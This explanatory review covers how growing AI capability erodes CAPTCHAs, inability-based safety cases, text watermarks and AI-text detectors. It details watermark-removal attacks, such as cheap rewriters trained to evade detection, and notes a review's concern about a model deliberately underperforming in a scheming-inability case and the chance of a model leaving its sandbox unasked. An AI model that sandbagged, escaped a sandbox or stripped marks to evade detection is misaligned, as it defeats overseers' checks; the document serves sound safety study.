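# Safety defences that a model's own strengths can defeat

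## Defences that depend on what a model cannot do

Some safeguards against the misuse or misbehaviour of artificial intelligence (AI) work only while AI systems are poor at a particular task. A text watermark, a hidden statistical signal in generated text, lasts only while it is hard to reword the text without making it worse. Human review protects people only if the system under review cannot persuade the reviewer to approve something harmful. Developers keep improving AI systems at tasks like these, mostly for reasons unrelated to the safeguards, and these improvements can weaken the safeguards as a side effect.

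A defence belongs to this class when developers are deliberately improving the skill that defeats it, so it can fail without anyone setting out to break it. For example, a company that wants an assistant to book flights will train it to read web pages, move sliders and fill in forms, and those skills will also get it through many of the checks that websites use to keep software out.

Other defences depend on something that skill does not supply. Writing better does not give a forger the secret key behind a digital signature. A model cannot leak a password that nobody gave it or send data over a network cable that isn't there. If a website charges a dollar per account, anyone who wants a million accounts must pay a million dollars. Some of these defences still depend partly on limits to a model's skill. A key protects a message only while certain mathematical problems stay hard, and developers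 are improving models' mathematical ability too. A sandbox, an isolated computing environment for running programs that might do damage, relies on software rather than physical separation, and software can have flaws.

### The CAPTCHA

The defence of this kind that most readers will have met is the CAPTCHA, a small test, such as a warped word or a grid of street photographs, that a website uses to tell people from programs. *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) describes its premise as economic rather than cryptographic, in that the task should be cheap for people and expensive for software. A fee of a dollar per account also relies on cost, but the fee stays the same when models improve, while the cost of using software to read a warped word falls.

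Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues (2003) formalised the idea in *CAPTCHA*, using a method from cryptography. The method is to choose a problem that experts believe to be hard, then prove that breaking the test would mean solving that problem. They call an AI problem (δ, τ)-hard if no current program answers a fraction δ of its instances correctly within running time τ, and if the AI community agrees that such a program is hard to find. A CAPTCHA is then a test that at least a share α of people pass with probability above β, and any program that passes it with probability above η must yield a solution to a hard AI problem.

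Hardness in this sense is a matter of consensus, and von Ahn and colleagues acknowledged that many AI researchers expected every such problem to be solved eventually. They also noted a difference from cryptography. If somebody learns to factor 1,024-bit numbers, users of encryption can move to 2,048 bits, but a warped word can't be made harder in the same way, so they proposed repeating the test. If the best program passes one time in ten, requiring two passes in a row cuts its chances to one in a hundred, and with enough rounds the designer can widen any gap between people and programs.

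"CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security" in effect rules out tests that depend on missing information and allows only those that depend on skill. A tester with a secret book could ask visitors to tell its paragraphs from machine-made ones, but anyone who obtained the book could pass without any advance in AI, so the test isn't a CAPTCHA by the paper's definition. The paper justifies this choice as a win-win situation, because either the CAPTCHA holds and websites can tell people from programs, or somebody breaks it and thereby solves a useful AI problem.

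The proof behind a CAPTCHA determines how much we are guaranteed to learn from a program that breaks it. In one design, the visitor sees a picture and a distorted picture, and judges whether the second was made from the first. A program that judges well can also be used to undo distortions. Someone can pair the distorted picture with each picture in the collection, run the program on every pair, and choose among the pairs it accepts. If the collection has *n* pictures and the program's success rate is η, the proof guarantees that this procedure finds the right original with probability at least η / (1 + 2*n*(1 − η)). With 1,000 pictures, the guaranteed probability is at least 33% for a program that passes 99.9% of the time. It is less than 0.5% for a program that passes 90% of the time, which is easily enough to ruin the test. The CAPTCHA that Yahoo! used at the time had no such proof, and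 Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik already had a program that passed it with a probability of about 0.8.

Computer vision researchers may welcome a model that can pass a website's image test, but the website's owner loses a defence and gains nothing from the progress.

*Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes how designers later kept changing CAPTCHAs as models learned to solve them. Neural networks learned to read distorted text, so designers turned to photo grids. Better vision models then recognised the objects in the photos, so designers turned to game-like logic puzzles. Models that handle text and images together now solve many of those puzzles. The paper attributes the models' success at each stage to general progress in machine perception and reasoning.

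### The measured decline

By 2023, people no longer outperformed automated attacks on the common types of CAPTCHA. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023) compares the results of 1,400 participants, who solved 14,000 CAPTCHAs of the kinds then in use, with those of the fastest published attacks. In the table, reCAPTCHA is Google's service and hCAPTCHA is a competitor's.

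| Type of CAPTCHA | People: accuracy | People: seconds | Programs: accuracy | Programs: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 50–84% | 9–15.3 | 99.8% | under 1 |
| reCAPTCHA, checkbox | 71–85% | 3.1–4.9 | 100% | 1.4 |
| reCAPTCHA, images | 81% | 15–26 | 85% | 17.5 |
| hCAPTCHA, images | 71–81% | 18–32 | 98% | 14.9 |

The comparison somewhat favours the programs. Their figures come from separate attack papers, each with its own conditions, and the human figure for distorted text measures how often participants agreed with one another. Ignoring capitalisation raises average agreement from 65% to 85%. Even so, the 2003 trick of repeating the test no longer helps with image grids. People pass 81% of the time and programs 85%, so two tests in a row would let through 66% of people and 72% of programs.

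Those programs were specialised solvers, and results for general-purpose models vary widely. *COGNITION* (2025) reports an average first-try success rate of 42.3% for models that take images as well as text, given only the instructions written for people. At that rate, at least one of three independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − 0.577³, about 81%, so the tests give little protection to a site that allows retries. The models almost never solved tests that required counting dice or matching rotations.

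Half a year later, *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten kinds of interactive puzzle. On clean pages, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 90%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 73.8% and GPT-5.4 70%. Distorted words were once the whole defence, but the five leading models each read at least 97.75% of them correctly. Clicking icons in a given order was harder, with a best score of 55.5%. Success rates fell on cluttered pages, and fell further when the model's clicks and drags had to form a valid route to the answer.

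Designers can still make puzzles that people solve far more often than models do. Liu and colleagues built 27 new kinds of puzzle around things that people do without much thought, such as judging where a shadow should fall. People solved 98.8% of the puzzles. The best model, GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, solved 5.9%, and the attempt cost about $3,122. Part of this gap comes from how the team selected the puzzles, since they kept a type only if a lightweight model passed it less than 30% of the time and people passed it more than 90% of the time.

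The gap also closed quickly. Seven months later, the *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) presented a model built to operate phones, computers and web pages. The model had a 54.5% pass rate on 15 of the 27 puzzle types, and Liu and colleagues consider even 50% a critical failure for a security check.

Claude Opus 4.6's scores should worry anyone who judges a defence by testing current models against it. The model averaged 90% in the tests by Song and colleagues but scored 2.8% on those 15 puzzle types. The choice of puzzles explains some of the gap. But in the *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* the model also scores only 26% and 23% on two older collections, so the surrounding software and the method of measurement probably explain much of it too.

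The anecdotes conflict as well. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) compares two. In an Anthropic incident document, a powerful Claude model went back and forth over a simple odd-one-out picture test until the test expired. According to unofficial reports, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished all 48 levels of a CAPTCHA-themed game. Schneier found it hard to know what to believe. Picture puzzles evidently still stop some models some of the time, but that gives site owners only weak protection.

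### What websites use instead

For years, websites have been relying less on CAPTCHA puzzles and more on other evidence that a visitor is human. When Searles and colleagues used reCAPTCHA on its easy setting, 85% of participants got a checkbox to click, a task that includes analysing the visitor's behaviour.

*Google is tying reCAPTCHA to Google Play Services* (Holwerda, 2026) points to a support page that lists a recent version of Google's background software as a requirement for verification on an Android phone. *Adiós a los semáforos* (Qué!, 2026) describes Google replacing the traffic-light pictures, which AI had made useless, with a QR code for the visitor to scan.

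A check on the user's device depends little, if at all, on what a model cannot do, because becoming more capable does not give a model an approved phone. However, the check shows only that approved hardware is present, which is not quite the same as showing that a person is, and it locks out people whose Android phones run without Google's software.

Google has also been testing a webcam check of hand gestures. According to McNeal (2026), in *Google wants you to prove you're human*, visitors who can't complete it get the old visual and audio puzzles, so the system is about as strong as those puzzles. James (2026) reported in *Google testing controversial webcam-based reCAPTCHA that asks for a hand scan* that testers had already beaten the experimental version.

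Checks that score behaviour also mistake some people for programs. A detector's false-positive rate is the share of people it wrongly flags as programs. *Aura-CAPTCHA* (2025), a research design that combines puzzles with a statistical classifier, has a reported rate of 3.1%. Suppose 100,000 visitors come to a site, 1,000 of them are programs, and a detector with this rate catches 90% of the programs. It flags 900 programs and 3,069 of the 99,000 people, so more than three quarters of the visitors turned away are human. As programs come to behave more like people, the designer can keep catching them only by accepting more false positives or finding a new signal.

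### Inability arguments

AI developers have been making the same kind of bet about their own systems. Several British industries already use safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a given setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments for AI into four kinds, which it illustrates with reasons a diamond might be safe from a robber. The robber is an infant (inability), the robber is in jail (control), the robber does not steal (trustworthiness), or the head of a security service vouches for the diamond's safety (deference).

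An inability argument holds that a system is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing, even with every restriction removed. A red team, a group of people who play the attacker, lists the ways the system or its users could cause a catastrophe. It then designs harmless stand-in tasks, chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out the real plans. Developers train the system on demonstrations of those tasks, to bring out any ability that ordinary testing would miss, and show that it still fails. They also have to argue that the system will stay incapable for as long as it is in use, and that the red team has thought of roughly the same plans as real attackers would.

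Clymer and colleagues rate evidence that a model lacks dangerous abilities as strong in the confidence it can give but weak in scalability, meaning how capable a system the argument can cover. They reason that a system that could automate half of all cognitive work in a large economy would likely also have some dangerous abilities, such as copying itself across the internet and earning enough money to keep running. Because usefulness and danger depend on the same skills, the argument stops working as models become more useful.

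Later work mostly agrees. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also predicts that early safety cases will rely mainly on inability and later ones will rely on it less. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) reports that language model providers had until then relied mostly on inability. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the abilities it would need to pursue hidden aims unnoticed. They objected that the tests observed behaviour in specific tasks, but the claim was that the model lacked an ability, and that nothing proved the model had not deliberately underperformed. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reworks the same case to rely on control measures and recommends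 seriously considering whether to drop the inability branch.

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) points out that control arguments also need the system's capabilities to lie below some threshold, so they too should eventually fail. Control measures such as watermarks, reviewers and sandboxes each assume that the attacker lacks the one skill needed to get past them, which is itself a small inability argument.

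### Capability, propensity and two kinds of attacker

Inability arguments concern a system's capability, or what it can do, while trustworthiness arguments concern its propensity, or what it tends to do when it has the chance. A system may fail a test because it lacks the skill or because it is holding back, so Clymer and colleagues want to see it fail even after training on the task.

Training can also add a skill that a model lacked. Qwen3.5-9B, a general-purpose model, passed 2.8% of the CAPTCHAs across Liu and colleagues' 15 puzzle types. The smaller of the UI-Venus-2 models, which is about the same size as Qwen3.5-9B but built to operate screens, passed 47.6%. Qwen's low score was therefore poor evidence that models of that size can't solve such puzzles.

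The distinction matters more for some threats than for others. A person may use a model to defeat a safeguard, as when a spammer opens accounts in bulk. Or a model may defeat a safeguard that its developer has placed on the model itself. In both cases the chance of a break is roughly

P(break) = P(attempt) × P(success given an attempt).

When the attacker is a person, someone will almost certainly try to defeat the defence, and the risk depends on the most capable tool that person can get. Training one model to behave well does not stop people from using another. When the attacker is the model itself, the risk also depends on whether it would try, since even a very capable model does no harm if it never does. The relevant capability is then that of one known system, which its developer can at least try to measure. Evidence that people can strip a watermark with a model's help is therefore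 evidence of capability, and is little use for predicting whether a model would leave its sandbox without being asked.

Some cases fall in between, such as an agent that meets a CAPTCHA while buying a ticket. The user asked for the ticket but may never learn about the check.

### Scaling laws

Developers would like to know in advance when a defence might weaken. Clymer and colleagues suggest that they could forecast a model's abilities by extrapolating from the computing power used to train it, and so keep a margin of safety. The usual tool is a scaling law, a fitted curve that relates performance to model size, computing power or another measure of scale.

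In an invented example, models fail a puzzle 80% of the time at some starting level of computing power, 40% of the time with ten times as much, and 20% of the time with a hundred times as much. Each tenfold increase halves the failure rate, so the curve is F = 0.8 × C^(−0.3), where F is the failure rate and C is computing power as a multiple of the starting level. The curve predicts a 10% failure rate at a thousand times the starting level. A site owner who could tolerate programs passing up to half the time would know to replace the puzzle before models used about five times the starting computing power.

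Success on real puzzles has been harder to predict. When Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash more room to reason, its success rate on their puzzles rose from 0.6% to 3.2%, which gave little hint of the 54.5% reached seven months later. Model size also had little effect. Increasing UI-Venus-2 from 9 billion to 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, added 6.9 percentage points, whereas the gap between its smaller version and the similarly sized Qwen model was about 45 points. For this defence, what developers trained a model to do seems to have affected success much more than scale did.

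## Paraphrasing and text watermarks

A text watermark lets a company check later whether a passage came from its AI model. Rewording can remove the watermark, and language models do a lot of rewording because people constantly ask assistants to polish and shorten their writing. The attacker is a person with access to such a model, perhaps a student with an essay or a spammer with thousands of product reviews.

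### How a green-list watermark works

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known design, the green-list watermark. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Before choosing each token, it scores every token in its vocabulary, and it is more likely to choose tokens with higher scores.

The watermarking software acts after the model scores the possible next tokens and before it picks one. It runs the previous token through a hash function, which turns each token into a number that looks random but is always the same for that token. It uses that number to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The software then adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token, so the model picks green tokens more often than it otherwise would. The split depends on the previous token, so a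 word that is green in one place may be red in another, and readers don't see the same words favoured throughout the text.

The bonus matters only where the model has several good options. After "Barack", the token "Obama" is so much more likely than any other that a bonus for the alternatives changes nothing. This protects the quality of the text but leaves almost no mark in predictable passages. The marked texts that the detector missed were typically near-copies of human writing that the model had memorised.

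Detection doesn't require the model. Anyone who knows the hash function, and the secret key if the company uses one, can rebuild the green list at each position and count the green tokens. If a share g of the vocabulary is green, a person who knows nothing of the lists will land on green tokens about a share g of the time. In a text of T tokens that makes gT green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of √(T g (1 − g)). The test measures how many standard deviations the actual count, G, lies above that average:

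z = (G − gT) / √(T g (1 − g)).

A detector that flags a text only when z is above 4 has a false-positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. At this threshold, Kirchenbauer and colleagues' detector caught 98.4% of watermarked texts of about 200 tokens when half the vocabulary was green.

If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, an unmarked text of 200 tokens would have about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 6. A marked text with 110 green tokens has 60 more than expected, which gives a z-score of about 9.8, far higher than chance would produce.

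### Dilution and length

If somebody rewords this text and 40% of the excess survives, there are still 24 more green tokens than expected by chance, but z falls to about 3.9, just under the threshold. If the text had been 800 tokens long, with the same proportions, the surviving excess would be 96 tokens and z would be about 7.8. Four times as much text doubles z because the excess grows in proportion to length, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of length.

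A year later, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2024), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, built their defence of watermarks on this. Rewriters tend to reuse some phrases and long words from the original, and these carry bits of the mark with them. If the share of green tokens in the reworded text exceeds chance by even a small proportion ε, so that G = gT(1 + ε), the detector can expect to reach a given z after

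T = z² (1 − g) / (ε² g)

tokens. In the example ε is 0.48, and the detector needs about 208 tokens to reach a z of 4.

The required length rises steeply as rewriting gets more thorough, because the formula squares ε. If 10% of the excess survives, the detector needs about 3,300 tokens, the length of a long essay. If 1% survives, it needs about 333,000, which is longer than most novels. Longer text can therefore offset dilution only when a fair amount of the excess survives, and a product review is too short for this to help much.

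In the 2024 experiments, a fair amount of the watermark survived rewriting. When volunteers reworded marked texts by hand to try to remove the mark, the detector could still find it after about 800 tokens on average, at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. The team also tested two automatic rewriters, GPT-3.5 and the paraphrasing model DIPPER. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a random marked text scores higher than a random unmarked one, where 0.5 is guessing. After automatic rewriting, AUC stayed above 0.85 for marked texts of 200 tokens and above 0.9 for texts of 600. GPT-3.5 also tended to summarise, cutting texts of 600 tokens to about 300 on average, so the detector had less text to work with.

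The original 2023 analysis by Kirchenbauer and colleagues covered only attackers whose models are much weaker than the watermarked one. They reasoned that a weak model would damage the text when rewriting it, and that anybody with an equally strong model could use it to write the text and avoid the watermark. This leaves out the possibility that a model is too weak to write a good essay but strong enough to disguise one by rewording it, which probably takes less skill.

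### The impossibility theorem

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, argue that this middle case is the normal one. They separate weak watermarks from strong ones. A weak watermark survives a specified set of changes, which at a minimum includes copying and pasting. A strong watermark is one that nobody with limited computing power can remove without clearly lowering quality. Their theorem, which they presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2024, rules out strong watermarks under two assumptions:

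- **Judging.** The attacker can tell whether a text answers the original request as well as the marked text does.
- **Reach.** The attacker can alter a text in a way that fairly often keeps it as good, and repeated alterations can lead to any part of the range of good answers within a reasonable time.

If both conditions hold, the attacker can, with high probability, obtain a text at least as good as the watermarked one that the detector does not flag. The attacker does not need to have the secret key or know which watermark the company uses, and can use weaker models than the one that wrote the text.

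This result is plausible because a detector with a very low false-positive rate must leave nearly all good answers unflagged, so unmarked good answers vastly outnumber marked ones. The attacker also doesn't have to preserve the meaning of the text. A student with a marked essay needs only another essay that would get the same grade.

Zhang and colleagues expect both assumptions to become easier to meet as models improve, mainly because checking an output is usually easier than producing it. A model that can write a good essay should be able to grade one, and an attacker could even use the watermarked model as the grader. Models that handle images and sound would extend the argument beyond text.

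They also offer a thought experiment. A watermark needs several good answers to choose among, so it can't mark the answer to a sum, which has only one. The more conditions a model can satisfy at once, the more narrowly a user can specify a request, until only one good answer remains and the text can't be marked. Models in 2023 couldn't satisfy the kind of conditions they had in mind, but the example shows why skill at following instructions could help users defeat a watermark.

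The team also tried removing watermarks in practice from texts by Llama2-7B, a small open model. Average z fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for the green-list watermark and from 8.2 to 1.5 for Unigram, a variant with one fixed green list. It fell from 3.5 to 0.7 for EXP, a scheme designed to leave the model's overall distribution of outputs unchanged. All three ended below 1.645, the threshold for a 5% false-positive rate. GPT-4 compared the altered texts with the originals on a scale from −1 to +1, and its average scores were between −0.07 and −0.09, a slight preference for the originals.

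### Testing the assumptions

Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, doubted that the assumptions hold in practice and tested each one.

To test whether repeated alteration can turn one good answer into any other, researchers took two answers to the same prompt, altered one of them up to 1,000 times, and asked a language model which of the two the result had come from. If alteration could lead to any good answer, the model could only guess and would be right half the time. Llama-3.1-70B identified the origin in 98.8% of 4,555 tests, and two stronger models identified it in the rest, so every altered text kept some trace of the original.

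This is good evidence that the altered texts stayed close to the originals, but weaker evidence that the watermark survived. A story about a lighthouse keeper is still recognisable long after it has lost its surplus of green tokens. The assumption about reach guarantees removal, but removal can also happen without it, and some of the texts in these tests lost their watermarks while remaining traceable to the originals.

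Better models could raise or lower this figure. Stronger classifiers make tracing easier, as the last few tests showed, but stronger rewriters could make it harder by changing the text more without spoiling it.

Harel-Canada and colleagues also question whether a path between good answers always exists. If one good story is *Star Wars* and another is *The Lord of the Rings*, many blends of the two will be muddled, and an attacker who insists on quality at every step may never get from one to the other. They acknowledge that larger steps or brief dips in quality might solve this.

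To test judging, the team collected human verdicts on 795 altered texts and compared automated judges with them. The best judge, a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained for the task, scored about 77% on F1, a measure of accuracy that balances two kinds of error. Llama-3.1-70B without special training scored 67%. Even at a rate of one in five, errors accumulate when an attacker relies on the judge repeatedly. Newer models are more likely to overturn this finding than the paper's others, since the judges date from 2024 or earlier. The paper says that cheap reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, could become accurate enough to sustain an attack.

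The team then tried to remove three watermarks with seven methods of alteration, which tests both assumptions together. They removed the mark 26% of the time on average. Ten volunteers compared samples of the texts that had lost the mark with the originals and judged about 60% to be worse, so the rate of removal without damage was about 10%.

I think the 10% average understates the risk facing a company, because it covers seven methods, including several that barely work, and an attacker would use the best one. After human review, the best method succeeded 49% of the time against SIR, a watermark that depends on the meaning of the preceding text, 23% against the green list, and 18% against a third scheme called Adaptive. The rewriters included DIPPER and the small Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o was too expensive to use as the judge, so the attacks relied on a cheaper one with an F1 of 70%. Better rewriters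 and judges would both raise the removal rate.

### Rewriters trained against watermarks

Removal works much more often when the attacker trains a rewriter for the purpose. In *Optimizing Adaptive Attacks against Watermarks for Language Models*, Diaa, Aremu and Lukas (2024) trained small open models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, to reword watermarked text. The provider's models in their tests were Llama2-13B and Llama3.1-70B, and the detector had a false-positive rate of 1%.

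Rewriters trained against the watermark in use evaded detection more than 96% of the time for each of the four main watermarks in the study. Those trained against a different watermark still evaded detection at least 94% of the time in the tests with Llama2-13B. Training took less than seven hours on one graphics processor and cost under $10. The attacker had neither the secret key nor access to the company's detector.

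Training for the task mattered more than general ability. Against the EXP watermark on text from the 70-billion-parameter model, Llama2-7B without this training evaded detection 62% of the time, and GPT-3.5 did so 86% of the time. With training, Llama2-7B evaded detection up to 97.6% of the time. GPT-4o wrote better prose than the small trained models but evaded detection less often. Among the trained rewriters, larger models wrote better text but evaded detection at about the same rate. Training for the task also mattered more than size for CAPTCHA solvers.

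The results depend on who judges quality. Diaa and colleagues found that their rewriters did almost no damage, but they used another small language model as the judge, and they call such judges imperfect and noisy. People who checked altered texts for Harel-Canada and colleagues found damage in most of them. *Vaporizer* (2026), which covers another set of attacks on several watermarks, reports that every successful removal did some harm to meaning, readability or grammar. Human review might therefore lower the 96% considerably, although nobody has measured by how much.

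How much loss of quality an attacker can accept depends on what the text is for. A spammer may not care about a clumsy sentence, but a student who hands in garbled work has gained little. *Vaporizer* suggests treating poor quality as a clue, by flagging texts that also have a borderline watermark score. That would put people who write badly or in a second language at more risk of a false accusation. The clue would also become less useful as paraphrasing tools improve.

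### Watermarks built to survive paraphrase

Designers have responded by moving the mark from the words to the meaning. But Falahati and Golab prove in *Fragile by Design* that, under idealised conditions, no watermark can be both robust to paraphrase and imperceptible, including one carried by the meaning. Real rewriters aren't ideal, so designers can still improve on green-list watermarks.

One approach places the mark in whole sentences. SemStamp, an early example, converts each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The previous sentence determines which region of possible meanings counts as green, and the model generates candidates for the next sentence until one falls inside that region. Swapping synonyms barely changes the numbers, so the mark survives. But good rewriters also split and merge sentences. When one sentence changes in this way, the green region for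 the next sentence changes too, and the detector loses the mark in both.

*AliMark* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) removes this dependence on the previous sentence. It uses one long secret sequence of zeros and ones, and each sentence encodes the next eight digits. The model writes 64 candidates for each sentence, and the software chooses one whose meaning matches those digits as closely as possible. The detector tries undoing a sentence split or merge at each point in the text and looks for the best alignment with the secret sequence, so losing one sentence no longer disrupts the watermark in the sentences next to it.

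The table shows the share of marked texts that the detector caught in one of the tests, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Pegasus rewrites one sentence at a time, while DIPPER and GPT-3.5 rewrite whole passages.

| Watermark | No rewriting | Pegasus | DIPPER | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 100% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| SynthID-Text | 100% | 5.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SemStamp | 91.4% | 65.8% | 20.3% | 17.0% |
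| PMark | 97.0% | 82.6% | 26.6% | 29.2% |
| AliMark | 100% | 93.8% | 55.8% | 60.2% |

AliMark roughly doubles the detection rate of PMark, the next best scheme, against the two stronger rewriters. On ordinary web text, however, it caught only 36% of the passages that GPT-3.5 had reworded. It also takes a lot of computation, because the company has to generate 64 sentences for each one it uses. With eight candidates instead of 64, and a looser false-positive rate of 5%, detection after GPT-3.5 rewording fell from 67% to 30%.

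The green-list row conflicts with the 2024 experiments by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, in which AUC stayed above 0.85 after paraphrasing by the same tools, GPT-3.5 and DIPPER. Part of the difference comes from the measure, since a detector can have a respectable AUC and still miss most watermarked texts at a low false-positive rate. In Li and colleagues' test, another scheme had an AUC of 0.85 after GPT-3.5 paraphrasing but caught only 6.6% of texts at the 1% false-positive rate. But the measure can't explain the whole difference, because the green list's own AUC in that test was 0.46, no better than guessing. The two teams watermarked text from different models, and they may also have used different watermark settings and text lengths. A company can't safely apply either result to its own product without repeating the test.

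*LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) describes a watermark made by steering the model's internal activity as it writes. The watermark survived paraphrasing better than the green list did, particularly in free-form writing. Accuracy fell slightly when the testers also paraphrased the human-written comparison texts, because paraphrasing made some of them look watermarked.

Companies that release their models openly face another problem because users run the software themselves and can leave out the watermarking step. In *OpenStamp*, Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026) build the mark into the model's final layer instead. Their detector catches at least 99% of marked passages in unaltered text at a 1% false-positive rate, and they found the mark more robust to paraphrase than earlier marks for open models. The developer has to keep the original version of that layer private, so the method can't protect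 models that are already public.

te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026), in *WoE Wrote It?*, hide a mark in a few components of a model so that its owner can recognise text from a stolen copy. Before any attack, their detector caught 92.5% of texts on average at the same false-positive rate. After 1,000 steps of further training aimed at the mark, between 60% and 66% remained detectable. Further training and paraphrase are separate threats, though, and a mark that withstands one may not withstand the other.

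Most of the encouraging results come from tests with old rewriters. Pegasus dates from 2020, GPT-3.5 from 2022 and DIPPER from 2023. DIPPER is the newest rewriter in Li and colleagues' comparison, and *LLM Self-Recognition* also used a version of it. The 2024 experiments on length used GPT-3.5 and DIPPER, which were reasonably current then but no longer are. The survival rates from these tests are therefore best read as upper limits on how often a watermark would survive rewriting by a current model.

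Diaa and colleagues used small rewriters that are now old, yet these evaded detection 96% of the time. A stronger model could hardly raise that rate, but it could do less damage to the text. In published tests, nobody has yet shown a text watermark that withstands a modern rewriter trained to remove it.

### SynthID-Text

Google's SynthID-Text is the best-documented watermark in public use. Google DeepMind (2024) announced in May that it was adding the watermark to text from the Gemini app and website. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature* that October, describes the scheme. It changes only sampling, the step in which the software picks the next token from the model's scores, and leaves training unchanged. The detector doesn't need to run the model, so checking text takes little computation. According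 to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind open sources AI text watermarking for Gemini*, Google also released the scheme as open-source software, so other developers can use it and researchers can test it.

In tests by Li and colleagues, detection of SynthID-Text was close to perfect on unaltered text. After GPT-3.5 reworded the text, detection fell from 100% to zero on one dataset, and to 3.4% on ordinary web text. Diaa and colleagues included SynthID in additional tests and report results consistent with their main findings. Li and colleagues watermarked text from a small research model, and detection rates may be higher with Gemini's longer answers and Google's own settings. Even so, SynthID-Text appears to be a weak watermark as Zhang and colleagues define the term.

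A weak watermark still has uses. Zhang and colleagues list several, including keeping AI text out of the data used to train new models and making it less convenient to cheat or produce misinformation. A company filtering its training data mostly encounters text that nobody has tried to disguise. A teacher whose student knows about watermarks is in a much worse position and can conclude almost nothing from a negative result.

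It is hard to establish how much AI text carries a watermark today. Google's 2024 announcement covers the Gemini app and website but leaves unclear whether text that other companies get through Google's programming interface is also marked. This matters to companies that must by law label AI text. Te Lintelo and colleagues noted in August 2026 that major providers have deployed or announced watermarks. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* that most providers don't publicly disclose whether they use them. Without that information and access to the detectors, an outsider who finds an unmarked passage can't tell whether a person wrote it, a model without a watermark wrote it, or somebody reworded watermarked text.

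### Watermarks that depend on a model's skill

Liu, Chen and colleagues study a kind of watermark that could get stronger as models improve. Someone with no access to a model's inner workings instructs it to leave a statistical pattern in its answer, for example by favouring words that begin with certain letters. A detector then looks for the pattern with the same kind of z-test used for a green list.

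Organisers of academic conferences can place such an instruction in the papers they send out for review, so that a reviewer who gives a paper to a model receives a marked review. ICML used a similar method in 2026 and flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of the total. This lets people who receive text check it without waiting for AI companies to act.

The method works only if the model follows the instruction and still writes well, and current models are poor at doing both. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested 14 leading models with three kinds of instruction, and none did both with all three. Some models ignored the pattern and others overdid it. Gemini 3 Pro followed the first-letter instruction so thoroughly that the detector separated marked from unmarked text perfectly, but the perplexity of its text, a measure of unnaturalness scored by another language model, rose from 4.3 to 67.6.

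Before training, the detector caught an average of 10% of the marked answers from Qwen3-14B, an open model, at a false-positive rate of 1%. After training, it caught 97%, and the quality of the answers stayed high. For GPT-OSS-20B, another open model, the detection rate rose from 34% to 97%.

A model's skill at following instructions therefore helps the defender here, whereas it helps the attacker in Zhang and colleagues' thought experiment. This advantage may not last, because a more capable model might also notice that an instruction came from the paper rather than the reviewer, and mention it. Rewording should weaken this kind of mark too, so for now the method mostly catches reviewers who paste in a model's answer unchanged.

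## Imitation of human writing and AI-text detectors

Most of the text that worries teachers and editors has no watermark they can check, so many use detectors that look for machine style instead. A detector scores each passage and flags it if the score is above a threshold. According to the research group Epoch AI, the commercial detector Pangram is a neural network trained on examples, while its competitor GPTZero measures how surprising the word choices are and how much that varies through the text.

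AI-text detectors work only if models write differently from people. Language models first learn to write by predicting human text, so one might expect the difference to shrink as they improve.

### A limit on every detector

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit that applies to any detector, however well designed. It depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text. Imagine a list of every possible text x, with the probability P_H(x) that a person would write it and the probability P_A(x) that a model would. Then

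TV = ½ Σ |P_H(x) − P_A(x)|.

The total variation distance (TV) between human and model writing is 0 if people and the model are equally likely to write each text, and 1 if no text could come from both. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes 1 − TV as the overlap between the two sources. When either source could have written a text, even the best possible detector can't be certain which one did.

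The theorem limits a detector's AUROC, which is the AUC of the watermark studies with AI and human texts in place of marked and unmarked ones. At any threshold, the share of AI texts that a detector catches can exceed the share of human texts that it wrongly flags by at most TV. Plotting the first share against the second for every threshold gives a curve, and the AUROC is the area under it. Since the curve can never rise more than TV above the diagonal, or above 1,

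AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2.

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is 0.2, a detector's AUROC can be at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, not much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. A detector with a false-positive rate of 1% could then catch at most 21% of AI texts. Catching 90% at that rate would require a TV of at least 0.89.

The theorem does not specify how large TV is for real models. Sadasivan and colleagues assumed that more advanced models come closer to human writing, and supported this with two small experiments, neither of which involved a modern assistant. In the first, larger networks came closer to a source of artificial three-token sequences. In the second, larger versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019, came closer to ordinary web text, but the team could estimate this only by sorting the whole vocabulary into five groups.

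### How more text helps

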